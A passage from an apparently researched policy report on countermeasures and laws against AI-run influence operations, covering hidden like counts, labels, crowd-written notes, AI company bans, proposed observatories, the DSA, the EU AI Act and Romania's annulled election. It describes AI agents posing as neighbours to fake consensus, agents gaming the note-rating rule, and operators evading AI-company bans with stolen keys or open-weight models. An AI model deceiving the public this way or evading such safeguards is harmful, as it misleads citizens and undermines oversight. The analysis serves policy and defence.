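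A platform can also hide like counts, which directly affects what readers believe about other people's opinions and doesn't require detecting fake accounts. Instagram began letting users hide the counts in 2021 but left them visible by default. In 2024, X made the names of a post's likers private but continued to show the number of likes. X's change protects people who like unpopular posts, but it leaves any false count on display and makes it harder for other users to see which accounts produced it.

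Hiding like counts removes true information as well as false. The resident who supports the housing estate might have found the courage to say so after seeing 60 real likes on a neighbour's post. An operator whose fake likes no longer show can also switch to comments, which language models have made much easier to write convincingly.

### Labels, locations and crowd-written notes

Some platforms let owners declare that an account is automated. This helps people who run honest bots, but an operator pretending to be forty neighbours will not declare those accounts. A platform could instead label accounts or posts that it believes are AI-generated, but this would depend on detectors that are unreliable on short posts and also flag people who use a chatbot to fix their grammar. TikTok requires labels on AI content. If readers come to trust such labels, they may assume that a person wrote any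 unlabelled post, which would help anyone who evades labelling to deceive them.

In late 2025, X began showing which country an account comes from. The Cambridge researchers support such labels but note that many of the vendors they studied sell ways around them. If a label forced operators to buy local phone numbers, how well it deterred them would depend on what those numbers cost. An operator targeting Japan would pay $4.93 for a local number instead of $0.08 for a Russian one, while an operator targeting the United States would pay $0.26.

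Location labels cannot expose a domestic operation. Rally Forge, an American marketing firm behind one of the networks in Appel and colleagues' study, impersonated Americans. A label can also mislead readers about an emigrant who still follows politics at home, or about a user who hides her location from her government.

Crowd-written notes leave it to other users to judge whether a post needs correcting. On X, volunteers propose a correction, and the platform shows it if contributors who usually disagree both find it helpful. Meta adopted a similar system in the United States in 2025. Adler and colleagues note that X requires each contributor to have a unique phone number, to keep out fake raters. At the Cambridge index's average price for X, a thousand numbers cost about $100, so the rule about disagreement has to provide most of the protection. Agents could try to get round that rule too,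 by voting on opposite sides for months before agreeing on the note their operator cares about.

Notes written by volunteers are suited to correcting false claims, such as the story about Zelenskyy's wife and the jewellery. They help little against synthetic consensus, because if forty accounts each say they dislike a housing estate, there is no claim a volunteer can check. A note could say that the accounts are fake, but volunteers rarely have evidence of this.

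### Bans by AI companies

An AI company can act before any content reaches a platform. Anthropic says that in each case in its September report, it disrupted the activity, used what it learned to improve its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. An AI company doesn't need a detector for AI-written text to do this, because it can see what its own model wrote and the instructions the model was given.

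A ban ends one customer's access to one company's models, but it does not necessarily end the operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that operators typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and that a Chinese influence operator used more than one AI model. Operators may not need their own account. In a criminal case in Anthropic's report, an attacker spent about three weeks using an AI access key stolen from a victim.

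Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, most firmly limit what AI companies can do. Their makers cannot see the prompts, close an account or withdraw a copy. The IO Factory simulation showed that such a model can run a thousand personas. Operators who switch to open models have to pay for computing power and maintain the system themselves, which will put off some small firms but may not deter a government such as China's, which OpenAI says already favours open models.

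Threat reports may do more lasting good than the bans, since a platform can use them to find the accounts the prompts were written for. LKM's network of fake newsrooms, for instance, had a customer account at Anthropic and hundreds of accounts on X. But others can also learn from each report how earlier operators were detected.

The main drawbacks for genuine users are surveillance and mistaken refusals. A trade union that asks for forty versions of a letter to a minister, one for each member to adapt, makes the same request as an astroturfing firm. A company that refuses both will hamper ordinary political activity, but to tell them apart it has to monitor its customers more closely.

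### Warnings for users and a shared observatory

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to offer optional "AI shields". A shield would score how likely a post was to come from a swarm, label suspicious posts with a short explanation, and let the user hide them or move them down the feed. Scoring would happen on the user's device to protect privacy. Users' anonymised feedback could serve as an early warning for everyone else.

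The proposal leaves the decision to readers, which is better than a secret penalty. But the warnings will be wrong whenever the detector that produces the score is wrong. With the detector in the earlier example, two out of three warnings would be on posts by genuine users. A warning on a real neighbour's post could leave a reader with a less accurate picture of the town than she had before. As Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge, the shared feedback is also open to attack. A swarm could approve its own posts and report its opponents'.

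Their other main proposal is an AI Influence Observatory, a network of universities, civil society groups and international bodies. Its members would agree on common standards of evidence, give vetted researchers protected access to data, and publish verified incident reports that regulators could act on. An impartial international body could investigate serious cases that cross borders.

The observatory would bring together evidence that is now split among platforms, AI companies and outside researchers, and that nobody routinely combines. If someone had combined the evidence on the Iranian accounts that Meta removed in August, it might now be clear whether agents were running them. The observatory would not need to recognise AI-written text, and it would place few burdens on ordinary users if it limited the data it used.

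Its weakness is that it would depend on the companies whose data it needs. Only TikTok responded when Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues asked platforms to comment on their findings. Schroeder and colleagues accept that voluntary cooperation may not be enough, because fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures from which platforms earn money, and politicians who benefit from manipulation may not want to stop it. They suggest financial pressure, such as excluding uncooperative platforms from app stores or advertising markets. They have not tested either proposal.

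Schroeder and colleagues also want to disrupt the market for manipulation, and payments are one place to start. Vendors in the NATO test took cryptocurrency, and investigators at Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit could reliably trace four of the ten payments. One address, which they linked to a seller probably based in Russia, had received about $265,000 in 26 months. That is very little for a business with customers around the world, and it would pay for the $1,667-a-day network for only about five months.

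### Measures ranked by dependence on recognising AI text

As models improve, measures that rely on recognising AI-written text are likely to weaken first, so the ranking below starts with the measures that rely on it least. A high rank does not mean that a measure is effective. Hiding like counts, for example, does not become less useful as AI writing improves, but it does nothing about fake comments.

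| Rank | Measure | What someone has to recognise | An obvious way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dearer registration, fees and rate limits | Nothing about the text | Pay more, or use a few accounts with a large audience |
| 2 | Hidden like counts | Nothing about the text | Post comments instead |
| 3 | Proof of personhood | A person who does not yet have a credential | Rent credentials |
| 4 | Location labels | Where an account comes from | Buy a false location, or operate at home |
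| 5 | Bans by AI companies | The purpose of a customer's prompts | Run an open-weight model |
| 6 | Crowd-written notes | A misleading claim, whoever wrote it | Express opinions instead of claims |
| 7 | Takedowns and discounted engagement | Shared control, sometimes inferred from similar wording | Separate the accounts' devices, timing and wording |
| 8 | AI shields | Posts that probably come from a swarm | Imitate a genuine movement |
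| 9 | Labels on undeclared AI content | AI-written text | Use a model the detector has not seen |

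## What the law requires and how far it is enforced

Platforms and AI companies adopt many of their measures voluntarily, so they can also drop them. Laws against covert influence take three approaches. Disclosure rules require people to reveal that an account or a text is artificial. Other laws make platforms responsible for reducing manipulation, and a third group punishes the operators. What an enforcer has to prove depends on the approach:

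| Approach | Examples | Who has to comply | What an enforcer has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rules | EU AI Act, California's bot law | Makers and users of AI systems and bots | An account or text was artificial and nobody disclosed it |
| Duties on platforms | EU Digital Services Act | The largest platforms | The platform's precautions were inadequate |
| Penalties on operators | UK National Security Act, Singapore's foreign interference law, US sanctions | Operators and the people who pay them | Who ran the accounts and, usually, for which foreign power |

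### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, the companies that run them must assess at least once a year how their services could harm elections and civic discourse, including through "inauthentic use or automated exploitation of the service". Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, such as changes to ranking or moderation. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

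The Act requires platforms to take reasonable precautions against networks of fake accounts, but sets no limit on the number of such accounts. A platform that took those precautions has not broken the law even if it hosts a large network. Failing to look for networks can be a breach even if nobody finds one.

Article 40 requires platforms to let qualifying researchers study publicly accessible data, such as posts and their like counts. Since October 2025, it has also let researchers vetted by a national regulator request internal data, if they need it to study risks to the EU and can keep it secure. This could eventually give outsiders some of the evidence that only platforms now have.

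### The fine against X

The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for deceptive design and a lack of transparency. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, describes three breaches, and EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)* gives the share of the fine for each:

- €45 million was for the blue checkmark, which looked like proof of identity although anyone could buy one without X checking who they were.
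- €40 million was for obstructing researchers. X's terms banned them from collecting public data independently, according to Pingen, in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*.
- €35 million was for an advertising archive that was hard to use and partly incorrect.

The first two breaches could help an influence operation, since its accounts can buy a sign of authenticity while researchers struggle to examine them. But the Commission did not find in this decision that X had tolerated any particular network, and it continued a separate investigation into X's measures against information manipulation.

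X and its owner, Elon Musk, have asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In September 2026 the US government applied to join the case on their side. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) describes the case as the first challenge to a DSA enforcement action to reach that court. The department objects to the Commission claiming jurisdiction over American companies and treating Musk and his other businesses as part of the entity liable for the fine. A Commission spokesman replied that the EU was enforcing its law objectively and had plenty of evidence (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

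### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a little-known independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election. The Constitutional Court annulled the vote on 6 December, after the government released intelligence documents alleging a coordinated campaign for him on TikTok with Russian support. According to the investigative outlet VSquare, the court found that irregularities had "distorted the free and fair nature of the citizens' vote", denied candidates equal opportunities and broken the rules on campaign finance.

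Officials and TikTok have since made several claims about the accounts:

| Claim | Who made it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| A small network with 1,781 followers supported Georgescu | TikTok, December 2024 | TikTok found and removed it |
| 27,217 accounts tried to promote Georgescu and the AUR party with mass comments | TikTok, in a 2025 report | TikTok traced them to a seller of fake engagement |
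| More than 20,000 accounts posted over 2.1 million comments supporting Georgescu | Romanian prosecutors | A criminal accusation and leaked case documents |
| About 25,000 accounts belonged to a network tied to Georgescu's campaign | Romanian intelligence | TikTok said in December 2024 that it had seen no evidence of this |
| Russia ran an online campaign with bots and trolls | Romania's prosecutor general, September 2025 | His office's account of its investigation |

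The first figure comes from ABC News' *TikTok defends handling of Romania election content in grilling by EU lawmakers*. The second comes from Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). VSquare reports the prosecutors' accusation. Romania Insider's *Romania's cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025) reports the claim about Russia.

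TikTok's denial and its later report could both be accurate. The denial, written on 7 December, 13 days after the vote, was about a network associated with Georgescu's campaign. A vendor's accounts can promote a candidate even if his campaign didn't hire the vendor. TikTok placed the vendor's activity in December, so it is unclear how much of it came before the vote. The prosecutors may be describing some of the same accounts.

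There is good evidence that someone used thousands of fake accounts to promote Georgescu. The public evidence does not establish who paid for them, whether Russia directed them, or how many votes they changed. If the prosecutors are right, each account posted about 105 comments, but that count does not measure how much the comments influenced voters.

Some of the financial evidence points to Romanians. *Stenograme* (Buciu, 2026) reports an allegation in an arrest document that the businessman Bogdan Peșchir put millions of euros into promoting Georgescu on TikTok, while Georgescu declared no campaign spending. The article also describes a campaign for Nicolae Ciucă, the Liberal candidate, that was allegedly diverted to help Georgescu. According to *Bogdan Peșchir, finanțatorul campaniei pe TikTok a lui Călin Georgescu* (Ilie, 2026), prosecutors charged Peșchir in October 2026 with 874 acts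 of corrupting voters. The offence is giving or promising voters benefits, so a conviction would not by itself show who ran the fake accounts.

Georgescu's own trial would not either. Mediafax's *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse him and 21 others of actions against the constitutional order, including an alleged plan to turn protests violent after the annulment.

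The Commission's case against TikTok is narrower. In *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024), the Commission said it would examine whether TikTok had adequately protected its recommendation system from coordinated manipulation, and how it handled paid political content. It also ordered TikTok to preserve data on election risks. The Commission could find TikTok's precautions inadequate without deciding whether Russia was involved.

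Almost two years later, the Commission has not reached a decision in its investigation of TikTok and the Romanian elections. A spokesman said in October 2026 that it was still requesting evidence (DailyBusiness.ro, *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România*, 2026). The DSA sets no deadline for a decision. In November, in a separate matter, the Commission accused TikTok of breaking the Act through its "rabbit hole" effect on users (Sîrbu, *UE acuză TikTok că încalcă regulile europene cu efectul „vizuină de iepure”*, 2026).

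Annulling an election can damage the norm that losers accept the result, whether or not an influence operation caused the result. The Venice Commission, a panel of constitutional experts at the Council of Europe, advised in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections solely on the basis of classified intelligence, because the public cannot check it. According to *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar penal* (Marin, 2026), prosecutors in Romania opened a criminal file in July 2026 after receiving 600 complaints about the annulment of an election there. The file does not name a suspect.

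### Whether duties on platforms censor speech

*The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026), a report by Republican staff of the US House Judiciary Committee, makes the most detailed case that the DSA suppresses legitimate speech. It draws on internal company documents. The Commission called its 2024 election guidelines voluntary, but a senior official told platforms that they would need "equal or better" measures if they departed from the guidelines. TikTok reported removing over 45,000 pieces of alleged misinformation before that year's European elections. Before Slovakia's 2023 election, TikTok's moderators had instructions to treat the statement "There are only two genders" as hate speech.

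The committee also cites a letter that Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible for the Act, sent to Musk in August 2024. Breton sent it just before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X, and warned of possible action against the platform. This is strong evidence that an official can use the Act to pressure political speech. The Slovak example is weaker evidence, because the instructions were TikTok's own and do not show that the Commission asked for that particular rule.

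Supporters of the Act reply that it targets illegal content and systemic risks while protecting free expression. bne IntelliNews' *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference* attributes this position to the Commission. House Judiciary Democrats' *Debunking Republicans' Misleading Report on the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA)* compares the Act's rules on illegal content with American laws on child abuse material and copyright. Companies can also challenge decisions in court, as X has done. This protects companies more than their users, because a platform that fears a fine may quietly remove lawful posts without ever going to court.

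Much of the committee's evidence concerns what people said rather than who controlled the accounts. A duty limited to fake accounts would threaten unpopular opinions less, though it would still harm genuine users whom detectors flag by mistake. The phrase "civic discourse" in Article 34 is broad enough to cover both what people say and who controls the accounts.

It is hard to tell how much the Act has reduced manipulation. In the NATO centre's tests, platforms removed far more fake accounts in 2025 than the year before. But VKontakte, which in practice is not accountable to the Commission, removed the most, and TikTok removed very few, even though the Commission had opened a case against it nearly a year earlier. The fine against X came after the test, so the results cannot show whether fines work.

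### AI disclosure rules in the EU

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act imposes several transparency duties. Companies that provide chatbots and similar systems must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. People and organisations that use AI professionally must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest.

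These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, except the marking duty for generators already on the market. The Commission had proposed giving those generators until February 2027 to add the marks, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2026.

On paper, the EU AI Act also binds covert operators, including foreign companies if their systems' output reaches people in the EU. Someone who uses an open model to pose as forty neighbours is arguably the provider of a system that must identify itself as AI. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, AI-generated text on public matters needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. A front company running a fake news site could claim to meet both conditions.

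Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use deliberately deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover AI swarms. But an enforcer would have to show that the deception seriously impaired people's decisions, or was meant to, and researchers have found such effects extremely hard to measure in real campaigns.

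### Why disclosure binds honest users more

Honest users lose very little by labelling their AI agents. A trade union's chatbot is just as useful to members when it is labelled as a chatbot. But a label would defeat the purpose of using agents to fake local opposition to a housing estate, because it would show that the objections did not come from residents.

Suppose a campaign is worth €200,000 to the customer who paid for it and would be worth nothing with labels. If the operator has a 1% chance of a €15 million fine, the expected cost of hiding is

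0.01 × €15,000,000 = €150,000

An operator can still gain financially by hiding. If it works from abroad and a regulator could collect only one such fine in ten, the expected cost falls to €15,000. The union faces a real risk of a fine because it has an office, a bank account and a public name.

From October 2025, an EU regulation required political advertisements to carry labels naming the sponsor. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU, citing the burden and legal uncertainty. Parties and charities that had advertised openly lost a way to reach voters, while operators of fake accounts did not need advertisements to reach them.

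Governments could also abuse disclosure rules by demanding that critics prove they are not bots. The House Judiciary Committee fears that the EU's plans for "user verification tools" could end online anonymity. Proof of personhood could reduce that danger, but only if users trusted whoever issued the credentials.

Disclosure rules still have some value against deception. Companies such as LKM, which have customers and offices in countries with working courts, have something to lose by breaking the rules. A platform or AI company can also cite the law when it closes an account used to break it.

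### California's bot law and its successors

California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, applies to public websites and apps with at least 10 million monthly US visitors. It bans using a bot to mislead a person in California about the fact that it is a bot, in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. An operator can comply by clearly disclosing the bot. The law places no duty on platforms and sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement relies on the state's general consumer law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

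Two of the law's conditions exclude much of what this field studies. The law defines a bot as an account whose posts are all, or nearly all, "not the result of a person", so an operator might avoid the law by having an employee approve each post. The bot must also aim to influence a vote in an election. If no vote were scheduled, the law would not cover fifty agents that make residents afraid to defend a housing estate, even though the agents are changing a norm.

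Newer state laws mostly deal with other problems. California's AI Transparency Act, which the state postponed to August 2026, requires large AI providers to put hidden marks in generated images, video and audio, but not in text. Utah and Maine require some businesses to disclose chatbots to consumers. More than 20 states have laws on deceptive AI-generated media in elections, but a federal judge struck down two of California's in August 2025. One required platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, which conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. The other restricted people who distributed such content, which violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech.

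### First Amendment limits

American courts strongly protect anonymous political speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled for Margaret McIntyre, who had handed out leaflets against a school tax without the name and address that Ohio law required. The Court called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority". Some of her leaflets were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", although she had written them herself. A broad ban on exaggerating how many people support a cause would have applied to her too.

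False statements also have some protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court overturned the conviction of a man who had lied about receiving a military medal. Lawmakers can punish fraud and other lies that cause specific harm, but it would be hard to show that one account falsely claiming to be a neighbour had caused such harm.

The Supreme Court has not decided how far these protections extend to posts by an autonomous agent. The person running the software has constitutional rights, though the software itself does not, and readers have an interest in receiving ideas. A law requiring only a short, factual label on automated accounts would be more likely to survive a court challenge than a ban. A judge would still ask whether the law forced people to speak, and whether it burdened users who rely on software for legitimate reasons, such as a disability.

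In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the US Supreme Court reasoned that a platform is expressing itself when it selects and ranks posts according to its own standards. An American version of the EU's Digital Services Act that told platforms how to reduce risks to "civic discourse" would therefore be vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge.

Foreign operators have much weaker First Amendment claims. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, and in 2012 it upheld a ban on campaign spending by most foreigners. However, Americans have a right to read foreign propaganda if they choose. The government therefore has the most legal room to act against foreign operators who hide who they are.

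### The shrinking of federal bodies that tracked foreign influence

The US government has cut back the offices that worked against foreign influence operations. Congress let the mandate of the State Department's Global Engagement Center expire in December 2024, and the department closed its successor in April 2025. In February 2025, the attorney general disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the foreign agents law only for conduct resembling traditional espionage. In August 2025, the director of national intelligence announced plans to scale back the Foreign Malign Influence Center.

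Supporters of the closures argue that officials had used the fight against foreign propaganda to pressure platforms into removing Americans' opinions. Some contact between officials and platforms did concern lawful domestic speech. But an agency can help expose a foreign network without asking anyone to remove an opinion, as US law enforcement did when it tipped off Facebook about the Russian network in Ukraine.

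The government continues to monitor Russian activity, which people familiar with US intelligence were still describing to reporters in October 2026. But people outside government now do more of the public attribution. According to Brandt's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, when the false video about James Talarico appeared, the private company Graphika and independent researchers linked it to Storm-1516, the Russian operation that pays influencers.

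### Penalties and sanctions on operators

The UK's National Security Act 2023 created an offence of foreign interference, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. Prosecutors must prove that a person used coercion, misrepresentation or criminal conduct, either for a foreign power or intending to benefit one. They must also prove that the person meant to interfere with something the law protects, such as participation in an election, or was reckless about doing so. Misrepresentation can include lying about one's identity or presenting true information misleadingly, so the offence can cover someone who poses as a British pensioner for a foreign state, even if every post is accurate. The Online Safety Act also requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk that people use their services to commit the offence.

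Singapore relies more on executive orders. Its Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act, whose main provisions took effect in July 2022, allows prison sentences of up to 14 years for covert online campaigns on behalf of foreigners. The home affairs minister can also order platforms to block accounts. In July 2024 the ministry used this power for the first time, ordering five platforms to block 95 accounts that it linked to the exiled Chinese businessman Guo Wengui. The accounts had spread claims that a foreign power was behind Singapore's change of prime minister.

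Such orders are faster than the Commission's fine against X, which took almost two years, but they are also easy to abuse. A minister from the governing party decides which speech is foreign interference, and those affected must appeal to a special tribunal because the law sharply limits review by ordinary courts. Human rights groups warn that the definitions could cover journalists and activists who work with foreign partners. The government replies that the law does not apply to Singaporeans who express their own views, but this is less reassuring if the minister's evidence is secret.

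American indictments and sanctions appear to have done little to deter Russian operators. In 2018 the United States indicted 13 people and three companies over the Internet Research Agency's campaign, but the Russians stayed out of reach of US courts, and prosecutors later dropped the charges against a company accused of funding the campaign. In December 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned a Moscow centre that researchers connect to Storm-1516. Less than two years later, Storm-1516 released the Talarico video. The Council on Foreign Relations article reports that over 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it.

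Sanctions could still raise an operator's costs in ways the public cannot see. They make it riskier for companies elsewhere to sell the operator hosting, accounts or AI services, and can freeze its money abroad. They should work best against commercial operators with foreign customers and bank accounts, and worst against state agencies that need neither. Governments can also impose them without a trial, so mistakes are hard to correct.

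### Domestic political actors

None of these penalties fits a party, company or government that runs fake accounts to influence its own country. Foreign interference laws apply only when a foreign power is involved. Domestic speakers have full constitutional rights, and their campaigns often include many sincere supporters. A rule broad enough to cover every deceptive campaign could also cover the union's newsletter or Margaret McIntyre's leaflets.

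Campaign finance law avoids part of this problem because it regulates who pays for a message, regardless of what the message says or whether software wrote it. In the Romanian case, investigators need not identify any AI-written comments to ask how a candidate who declared no spending received promotion allegedly worth millions. But finance rules usually cover only election spending, so they miss unpaid volunteers and campaigns that shift a norm between elections.

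The biggest difficulty arises when the government is the operator, because it also controls the police and appoints many of the regulators. Schroeder and colleagues describe digital influence in Ethiopia as part of organised state efforts to manage political narratives. Such a government could use a law against fake accounts to silence its critics as supposed bots while its own network kept posting.

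South Korean law bans the National Intelligence Service from political activity, and in 2018 the Supreme Court upheld a four-year prison sentence for Won Sei-hoon, who led the agency during the 2012 presidential campaign, for violating it. The ban applies to state agents rather than citizens, so it poses little threat to free speech. But the final judgment came more than five years after the election, and by then the winner, Park Geun-hye, had already been removed from office over a different scandal.
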